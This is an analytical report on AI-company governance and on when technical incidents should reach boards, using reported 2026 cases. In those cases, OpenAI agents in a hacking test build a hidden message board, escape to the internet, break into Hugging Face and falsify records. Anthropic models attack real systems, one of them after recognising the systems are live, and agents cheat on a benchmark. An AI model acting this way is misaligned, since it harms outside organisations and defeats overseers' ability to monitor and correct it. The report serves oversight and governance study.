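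Before the listing, the Trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), cites the company's certificate of incorporation for this right. Advance notice helps trustees step in before a planned transaction, but incidents are not planned, so the trustees would need a separate rule requiring managers to report unexpected behaviour.

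The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors it elects. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three of the seven directors outright. It also nominates a fourth, which would give it a majority, but a board committee must consent before that director can join or be removed, and the founders are likely to control the committee. Sharma also mentions extra approval requirements for one seat. If the Trust and the founders disagreed about an incident, the Trust could be sure of choosing only three directors.

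Stockholders can also override the Trust in some circumstances. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this safeguard, which requires a supermajority of stockholders that increases over time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

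These terms protect Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from its founders. There is a good case for protecting it from investors. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says that Twitter's directors could not refuse Elon Musk's high offer in 2022, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that situation. But in an AI incident, overseers are more likely to disagree with the people who run the company, who at Anthropic include the founders.

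The Trust's membership raises similar questions about independence and expertise. In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trustees in October were a global health leader, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist, with one seat vacant. All four have experience of large institutions, but none is a professional AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

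Outsiders have little chance of enforcing the Trust's terms. Sharma reports that, to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and must keep holding it throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, that stake could be worth roughly $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the terms.

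The table compares the main bodies at the two companies.

| Body | Being informed | Advising | Approving or vetoing | Replacing managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Assesses models' risks | Recommends safeguards | No | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews safety processes and can ask for data | Yes | Can require changes and halt releases | No |
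| OpenAI Foundation's full board | Partly through the committee | Yes | Through the committee | Appoints and removes the operating company's directors |
| Anthropic's board | Has a committee that helps oversee model safety | Yes | Must approve some Risk Reports | Can dismiss the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Had a right to notice of certain actions before the listing | Advises on major decisions | Must approve some Risk Reports | Elects directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive |

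OpenAI's committee formally has the stronger veto, because it can halt a release regardless of managers' reasons for going ahead. Fortune described a paper that nevertheless judged Anthropic's structure better, while noting that a supermajority of investors can end the Trust. Neither company has published a rule that guarantees its overseers a report on every serious incident within a set time.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the rating of safety frameworks

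Google, Meta and xAI have no body like the Trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has long controlled a majority of its votes, and two of Google's founders have done the same at its parent company, Alphabet. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose recent stock market listing concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times. A safety committee at Meta or SpaceX could ask questions and make recommendations, but the chief executive can vote its members off the board.

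Published safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, allow a broader comparison. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Each of the 780 scores came with quotations and reasons so that readers could check it.

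The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

Companies fell furthest short of their peers' best practices in governance. Combining those practices would have earned 75%, but the median score was 20%. Only three of the twelve companies had oversight by a board-level risk committee. Seven scored zero on internal audit, a team inside the company that checks whether managers follow the rules. Only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail, and three others mentioned a related role. The remaining eight, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero on that criterion. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made final decisions or could veto them.

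Committees are cheaper and better understood than methods for controlling a misaligned agent, so immature science is unlikely to explain these gaps. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some of the technical methods do not exist yet.

The ratings measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, so it omits the power to halt releases that the company's committee gained that October. Anthropic's policy scored highest, but its current version still leaves most final decisions to the chief executive and one other official.

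### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for more from companies than most frameworks did. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The committee, the fourth and last layer of the accord, is supposed to consist of independent directors and receive reports on how the other layers are working.

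Of the four powers, this is mainly the power to be informed, and its value would depend on who writes the reports. If the external auditor reports directly to the committee, directors get evidence that managers have not filtered. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms guarantee such evidence. If all reports go through the chief executive, the committee adds little to an ordinary board briefing.

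The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI's committee already existed, and Christiano had joined it three weeks before the accord. Anthropic disclosed its two-member committee in its prospectus in October. Both companies can therefore claim to have the fourth layer, although Not For Private Gain's complaint about overlapping boards raises the question of whether all of OpenAI's committee members count as independent. The accord does not require Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI to prove that they have set up such a committee.

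### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. This is the best-known test of a board's power over an AI developer, though it did not involve an AI incident. The board had complete legal authority to dismiss him. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits.

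Altman was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and employees who held valuable equity. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The precise reasons remain in dispute.

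According to Toner, the directors could replace the chief executive but could not rely on him to keep them informed. This weakened their position when they acted. They gave employees and investors little evidence to justify a decision that threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion, so those with a lot of money at stake had no strong reason to side with the board.

Those same groups could pressure a safety committee that halted an important release. Sharma recommends that, before approving a launch, boards have the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills and customer obligations that would continue. Directors are harder to pressure if they already know the company can afford to wait.

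A veto over one release is also easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because it leaves him in his job and the staff's equity mostly intact. That may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance. Still, the two delays he described may have done OpenAI little harm, and nobody has publicly tested the committee against a launch that investors were counting on.

During the crisis at OpenAI, clients and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. The structure in the 2026 prospectus makes a sudden dismissal less likely, because the Trust would have to work through directors and cannot be sure of choosing a majority of them. It also gives staff a more formal role than OpenAI's employees had when they revolted to reverse their board's decision. Anthropic's employees have a class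 of stock that carries votes on certain matters and, if Mowshowitz is right, they can join the founders in overruling the Trust.

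## When a technical anomaly should reach the board

Directors can act on an incident only if they hear about it while there are still decisions to make. Most anomalies don't need their attention. A developer that runs thousands of agents sees failed connections, odd files and tripped alarms all the time, and engineers fix nearly all of them without consulting anyone senior. Companies therefore need an escalation threshold, a rule set in advance for which events staff must report, to whom and how quickly. Without one, each person who hears of an anomaly has to guess, usually when they understand it least, whether the next person up would want to know.

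### Thresholds based on harm, boundaries and patterns

The simplest threshold is actual harm: staff report an event once it has injured someone, damaged a system, exposed private data or cost more than a set sum. This rule produces few false alarms, but the report comes after the damage. At an AI developer it may come later still, because an agent that has left its sandbox can do harm on someone else's computers, where the victim may notice it long before the developer does.

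Under a boundary threshold, staff report an event when a system does something the developer had ruled out, whether or not anyone is harmed. Staff need to know where the boundary lies, but not why the system crossed it or what might follow. A purely technical definition of the boundary leaves gaps. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using the package store as a message board, leaving notes there for one another. They did this with a shared login that OpenAI had given them to fetch software, without exploiting any flaw. A rule about agents communicating outside approved channels would have covered this, but a rule about broken access controls would not.

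A pattern threshold covers events that are too small to report individually. A company might require a report when the same system has three unexplained anomalies within sixty days, or when two teams separately notice the same odd behaviour. This kind of threshold takes the most work, because someone has to keep one log across teams that use different tools and different names for the same thing. A long enough log will also contain some coincidences that look like patterns.

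Counting anomalies works even after people have stopped being surprised by them. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damage to booster rocket seals after earlier flights, but managers came to accept it because the shuttles kept coming back. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where one employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain.

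### Severity scales in nuclear power and aviation

An organisation turns a severity scale into a reporting threshold by choosing the level at which a report becomes compulsory. The best-known severity scale is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents at level 7. The IAEA asks countries to tell it within 24 hours about events at level 2 or above.

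Raters using the nuclear scale consider how much radiation reached people or the environment, what happened to the barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. Failed protection counts by itself, so an event that releases no radiation can still reach level 3. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain was rated level 3 because it disabled several safety systems. Raters can also add a level when an event repeats an earlier one and the operator has not learned from it.

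Ratings can lag behind events. Japanese authorities first rated Fukushima at level 4, raised it to level 5 six days later, and reached level 7 only after a month. A company that waits for a firm rating may therefore tell its directors too late. It would do better to apply the threshold to the worst rating that staff cannot yet rule out.

The US Federal Aviation Administration records a runway incursion whenever an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission, and grades it from A (a collision narrowly avoided) to D (no immediate danger). An AI developer could similarly log each time its system crosses a boundary, and grade the event by how many working safeguards remained between the system and the outside world.

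### Who knew what before the Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of a company failing to escalate AI warnings comes from the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked its outside investigators to examine only July 7 to 13, so the account of the earlier warnings is the company's own.

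The first note on the message board dates from May 12, when an agent in training asked others to upload a file it could not find. Other agents discovered the notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what the team did with the information. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew of the internet access in late May, which is true only in the sense that some employees did. The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the message board.

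On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package store. A port sweep alert came the next day. While tracing it to a hacking evaluation, responders found that the agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the network. On-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop.

That advice has some merit. The test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, so responders had reason to expect traffic that looked hostile. But telling someone senior doesn't require stopping the test, and a phone call is much less disruptive than halting an evaluation. There is no published evidence that anyone made such a call.

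Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the store knocked it offline. Responders investigated on July 5 and found that an intruder had administrator-level control. They revoked the agents' logins, blocked the route the agents had used and had a rebuilt store running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of agents communicating with one another. Yet responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. The information seems to have stopped inside the response operation, well below the executives.

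On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the store's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. JFrog heard about this part of the problem within about a day, but the public record does not show whether any director did. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight GMT on July 8, and they built a new message board later that day. From July 11 to 13, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, so an escalation rule could not have helped during those three days. The company had tools for monitoring models' written reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations, as Not For Private Gain points out.

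Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research systems, which other agents had already penetrated. Those agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports.

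OpenAI's responders linked the agents' activity to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21 and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for the July 19 alert, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm the link.

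The first known public mention of the safety committee was on July 24, when OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the company's review (Fortune, 2026). The committee evidently knew of the trouble by then, but the public record does not show when it found out, and directors could have learned at any point in the eight weeks after the internal team saw the trouble. OpenAI says its teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, but it gives no date for telling directors. Not For Private Gain has called on the company to disclose what it did to keep the committee informed as staff discovered each of the earlier incidents.

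### Which threshold would have sent the warnings upward

The table applies each kind of threshold to the events as staff could have understood them at the time.

| Event | Harm | Boundary | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the message board and internet access | Not met | Met, because agents had left their permitted channels | Possibly met, if anyone had noticed the failed escape attempt of May 8 |
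| June 27: responders trace an alert to the evaluation | Not met | Met | Met, as the second sighting of the board in about a month |
| July 5: responders find the store compromised | Met only if an internal outage counts | Met | Met |
| July 7: evaluations resume | No new harm | No new crossing, but an earlier one should have required approval to restart | Already met |
| July 11–13: agents break into Hugging Face | Met, but OpenAI was unaware | Met, but OpenAI was unaware | Met, but OpenAI was unaware |
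| July 20: OpenAI finds the link | Met | Met | Met |

Under a harm threshold, directors would probably have heard on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. A boundary threshold would have required a report more than six weeks before the intrusion began. The pattern threshold would have been most useful on June 27, because a port sweep during a hacking test could look routine, but a second sighting of the same forbidden message board would show that the behaviour was recurring. This threshold would have worked only if the responders had known what the other team saw in May.

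A company should therefore rely mainly on boundaries, use patterns to catch what a boundary rule misses, and make escalation to the board mandatory when there is harm. OpenAI is moving this way. The escalation triggers it is drafting include attempts to get round a boundary, whether or not they succeed, and unauthorised coordination between agents. Its description does not specify which triggers would involve the board.

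An earlier report might not have prevented the intrusion. Directors who heard in May that agents had left notes in a software store might not have acted on it. The best opportunity was probably July 6. The agents had another way out of the store, and a committee member who knew the history could have asked about other exits before evaluations resumed.

### How many reports a threshold produces

A low threshold produces false alarms, and because serious incidents are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even when people sort the reports well. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

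Suppose a developer records 1,000 anomalies a month, of which 2 are serious. Staff doing triage, the first quick sorting of alerts, correctly pass on 90% of the serious ones. They also mistakenly pass on 2% of the other 998. In an average month, the reports going up are:

- serious: 0.90 × 2 = 1.8
- not serious: 0.02 × 998 ≈ 20

That makes about 22 reports, of which 1.8, or 8%, are serious. Triage has therefore raised the share of serious events about fortyfold, from 0.2%. But an executive who reads the reports will find that roughly eleven out of twelve are not serious, and may wrongly conclude that triage is useless.

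A committee that met every three months would have about 65 of these reports to read at each meeting, which is too many for part-time directors. Stricter triage would reduce that number but miss more of the serious incidents. If staff passed on only 1% of the harmless anomalies and 70% of the serious ones, the committee would receive about 11 reports a month, or about 33 per meeting. The number of serious incidents missed at triage would rise from about 2 a year to about 7.

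A second review works better than stricter triage. Suppose specialists spend a day examining the 22 reports, keep 95% of the serious ones and discard 90% of the rest. About four reports a month then reach the committee, and nearly half are serious. The two stages together miss about 3.5 serious incidents a year. This assumes that the specialists don't share the blind spots of the people doing triage, which may be optimistic if both groups read the same logs.

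A real company would not know its catch rate, because nobody hears about the incidents that triage missed. It could estimate the rate by having someone re-examine a random sample of dismissed anomalies each month. Directors can ask for this estimate without understanding the technical details.

### Combining weak signals

The 8% figure applies when each anomaly is assessed separately. Several signals of the same event can together justify a report even if none would alone. Odds make the arithmetic easier. If 2 anomalies in 1,000 are serious, the odds for any one of them are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. A signal that is six times as common in serious incidents as in harmless ones multiplies those odds by 6.

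In a second illustrative example, three such signals turn up, and they are independent of one another. The odds become

(1 × 6 × 6 × 6) to 499 = 216 to 499,

which is a probability of 216 ÷ (216 + 499), or about 30%. One signal alone would have given 1.2%, and two would have given 6.7%.

Whether 30% is enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If p is the probability that the incident is serious, a report is worth making when p times the harm from missing a serious incident is greater than (1 − p) times the harm from a needless report. If missing one is 20 times as harmful, the break-even probability is 1 in 21, or just under 5%, and two signals would be enough. Staff who wait until they think an incident is more likely than not to be serious are treating the two mistakes as equally harmful.

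This calculation depends heavily on the signals being independent, meaning that among serious incidents, seeing one signal makes the others no more likely, and the same is true among harmless ones. If a single faulty log feed can set off all three alerts, the second and third add almost no evidence after the first, and the probability stays close to 1.2%. If each later signal still carries some new information and multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 6, the probability is about 5%. Dependence can also make the evidence stronger than the multiplication suggests, as when two signals often occur together in real escapes but hardly ever do by accident.

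Responders faced a version of this problem on June 27. The May sighting and the June alert both involved the package store, so a badly configured store might have explained some of both. It would not have explained why agents that were supposed to work alone were writing to one another. By July 5, responders no longer needed to weigh the two signals together, because evidence that an intruder controlled the store was enough on its own to justify telling the board.

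### What a first report to directors should contain

The first report should go out before staff understand the cause, and within a fixed time such as 24 hours. It can fit on a page if it covers:

- what staff observed, when, and how it came to light
- which boundary the system crossed and whether it is still running
- what staff have confirmed, what they only suspect, and the most plausible harmless explanation
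- who outside the company may be at risk, and whether any legal deadline has started
- earlier events involving the same model, system or behaviour
- who is in command, what they have decided and whether anyone disagreed
- what the directors need to decide, if anything, and when they will hear more

The line on earlier events is easy to leave out, and in OpenAI's case it would have mattered most. An illustrative report for June 27 might have read: "Agents in a hacking evaluation have scanned the research network and are exchanging messages through the package store, which the company does not allow. Another team saw the same message board in May, along with forbidden internet access, and nobody has yet checked whether these agents can reach the internet too. The evaluation is still running, and on-call staff see no need to stop it. Directors have nothing to decide today and will get an update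 tomorrow."

A director with no technical training could see what was wrong with the last part. The report should leave out how the agents got in, because directors don't need those details and including them would make the report dangerous to circulate.

### A direct line past the chief executive

The chief executive's control over what reaches the board is a weakness when the news is bad for a product launch. Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees are the only source for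 the claim that no new safeguards followed. OpenAI answered that it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

A direct line would give the head of safety and the chief information security officer the right to tell the committee's chair about an event at the same time as they tell the chief executive. For events above the threshold, they would have a duty to do so. Similar reporting lines already exist elsewhere. Federal Reserve rules require the chief risk officer of a large US bank holding company to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. US securities law requires the audit committees of listed companies to have a procedure for receiving employees' confidential complaints about accounting.

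Directors might start giving orders in the middle of an emergency, or officers might go over the chief executive's head to win ordinary arguments. Both risks are manageable if the line is only for sharing information, and if the threshold, rather than the officer's discretion, determines when to use it. The officers would also need some protection, such as a rule that the company can't dismiss them without the committee's consent.

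A reporting line from two officers would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the June 27 warning apparently never reached an officer. Employees also told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. If so, one of the officers reporting to the committee would have been among the people whose decisions it most needed to question. Alerts about the most serious boundary crossings should therefore go to the committee's chair automatically, and staff need their own separate channel.

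Directors may also fail to act on a warning that reaches them. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, OpenAI staff raised concerns about operational security with top leaders and the board over several years, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Those concerns were about outsiders stealing the company's technology, so they show little about how the board would have treated a warning about agents.

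### The risk of burying important reports

The main objection to low thresholds and direct lines is that directors will stop reading the reports. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised this. A committee that receives 22 reports a month, 20 of them false alarms, may similarly miss the two that matter, and there will be a record that its members received the warning.

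This is a good argument against sending everything to directors in the same form, but a weaker one for raising the threshold, because a company can separate urgent reports from routine ones. A phone call to the committee's chair that day is justified if an agent has reached the internet without permission, taken control of a security system or accessed another organisation's computers. Less serious crossings can wait for a monthly table showing how many there were, which systems they involved and how many remain unexplained. A director could notice from the table that the package store kept appearing.

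How well this would have worked at OpenAI depends on how many other anomalies its staff handled between May and July, a figure the company has not published. If there were a few dozen, a boundary rule would have added almost no work for the committee. If there were thousands, the three warnings that look clear in hindsight would have been much harder to pick out, and the committee would have depended on a second review to find them.

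## How a board can assess an incident it cannot investigate itself

The people who report an incident to the safety committee have often designed the test that went wrong, chosen its safeguards or decided to keep it running. Even if they are honest, they may misjudge their own work, and few directors could interpret an agent's logs well enough to check it. Jonas Schuett warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that executives may also tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

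Directors do not have to repeat the investigation, but they do have to decide whether it is good enough to act on. They should look for answers to five questions:

- What did the system do, and in what order?
- Why did it do that?
- Could the same thing happen again, in this system or another?
- How far did the incident reach, including into systems that nobody has checked yet?
- How confident are the investigators, and what evidence have they not seen?

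A director without technical training can press investigators on what share of the relevant records they have examined and how they worked that out. Investigators should be able to answer both questions.

### Telling a faulty test from a misaligned model

An agent that breaks into another company's computers may leave much the same evidence whether the test was faulty, the model was misaligned or a person was directing it. The company's response should depend on the cause.

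| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured test | The settings gave the model access nobody intended, or the instructions gave it false information | The model carries on after recognising that it has left the test | Repair the test and check others with the same design |
| Misaligned model | The model's written reasoning shows that it knew an action was off limits, and the behaviour recurs in sound tests | The model stops once it has accurate information | Restrict the model wherever it runs, and study how training produced the behaviour |
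| Human misuse | Someone's prompts or logins match the harmful actions | Complete records contain no such prompt and no unexplained login | Block that person's access, preserve the evidence and look for other misuse |

More than one explanation of an incident can be true, as Anthropic's incidents show. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player hacks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic ran the tests with an outside company, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic also said that its prompts had described the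 environment as a simulation with no internet access, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

The three models reached real targets, but each responded differently to signs that the targets were real. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet, but then took the system date of 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that the model had worked out that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise.

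Anthropic mainly blamed the configuration and said the models had not deliberately tried to escape or pursue their own objectives. That is a fair account of the internal model and perhaps of Mythos 5, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued. The models were not compared under controlled conditions, since they faced different targets and clues. A board could ask engineers to put each model in a properly sealed test, plant the same signs that the target was real, and count how often it stopped. Directors have reason to ask, because it is cheaper for a company to repair a test than to restrict or retrain a model.

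### What management can find by itself

Management's report is the quickest source of evidence, and the people who write it have the best access to the records. Anthropic's review of its past cybersecurity tests shows how much a company can find once it decides to look. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and urged other laboratories to do the same. According to CRN, the review started on July 23, and Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations later that day when it found evidence that models might have escaped.

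The review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations, including four that attacked the same organisation. The earliest of the six dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. Two of the three victims also did not notice until Anthropic contacted them.

With six such runs among 141,006, someone who read 1,000 at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of them. A search for rare incidents therefore has to target a particular sign, and searchers find only what they thought to look for. In its review, Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A search like that could miss agents that stayed inside the sandbox and left one another messages.

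Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and the number of incidents rose to four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four came from test environments that the same partner had built. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The common origin helps a board judge the risk of recurrence, because it identifies a supplier whose other tests need checking. It is weaker evidence that the models are sound, because the faulty tests may only have given them their first chance to misbehave.

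Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found. But it chose the search terms, classified the results and decided what they meant, so its directors still depended on management for the explanation.

### Investigators hired through lawyers

A board that doubts management's account can hire a law firm, which may then hire technical specialists. Lawyers are good at establishing who knew what and when, since they can collect emails, interview employees separately and compare their stories. After OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed directors and executives and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

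This kind of investigation would suit the unanswered questions about the warnings of May and June 2026, such as why news of the message board never reached senior leaders. It is less suited to explaining why a model acted as it did, unless the specialists can run their own experiments. If the general counsel hires the law firm, management can still decide which questions it asks, so the safety committee should hire the firm and receive the findings directly. Legal privilege may then restrict who else can read them.

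### The case for internal audit

An internal audit team reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, so it does not answer to the managers it checks. Schuett argues that frontier developers need such a team. In his account, the chief risk officer tells directors how much risk the company is running, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment.

He suggests that auditors could check whether an AI developer skips tests for some dangerous skills, whether researchers play down worrying results from models they built themselves, and whether staff follow the company's safety framework in practice. A promise to pause development is especially easy to evade, because a pause is expensive and the people who would have to order one have an incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors would look for these problems by attending meetings, interviewing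 staff and reading documents. They could also hear from employees who are afraid to raise a concern with their managers.

In the spring of 2026, such a team at OpenAI could have asked which tests the company's monitoring tools covered, and the answer would have exposed the gap in the hacking evaluations. Asking that question takes little technical skill, but someone has to be responsible for asking it.

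Schuett concedes that auditors can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months, though he considers such a delay worthwhile. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he wants outside assessors as well. The benefits also depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. There is also no established method for auditing a frontier developer.

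This doesn't defeat his argument, but it limits what auditors can contribute after an incident. They could reliably find out whether a monitor was switched on, but they would struggle to establish why 700 agents joined an attack and would probably have to rely on the company's researchers to explain it.

Schuett wrote that no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function. That is no longer true of every developer, since five of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues rated in December 2025 scored above zero on internal audit.

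### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Independent evaluators bring technical skill from outside the company. Before the summer's incidents, METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version (METR, 2026). Reviewing a company's report is quicker than investigating from scratch, but the reviewer starts from the questions the company chose. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and have the motives behind the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

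OpenAI agreed to such an investigation on July 29. METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They were unusually open about the terms of the investigation in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agreement listed seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed earlier: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the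 effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs.

The researchers could address three of a board's five questions: what happened, why it happened, and how confident they were. Directors would have to learn from OpenAI's staff how far the breach had reached and whether it could happen again.

The formal study period ran from June 26 to July 13, but in practice the researchers studied a single week, because nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI had erased the earlier message board when it rebuilt the package store, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before then.

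The researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days, and two further invitations brought the total to six. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and limited it to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers kept the right to state whether the cuts mattered, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

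### How the researchers found the missing evidence

On their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To test whether these were enough, they took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

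OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had accessed the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers drew another 100 random messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to an agent in the set, leaving one unexplained. With a sample of this size, the true share of messages from unknown agents could still be close to 5%, but is unlikely to be much higher.

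This check made the investigation more credible than any assurance from OpenAI could have, and it changed the findings. During the last visit, for example, the researchers learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records. Any board can ask for the same check on management's report.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, though they had not meant to include any such tasks. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found the message board.

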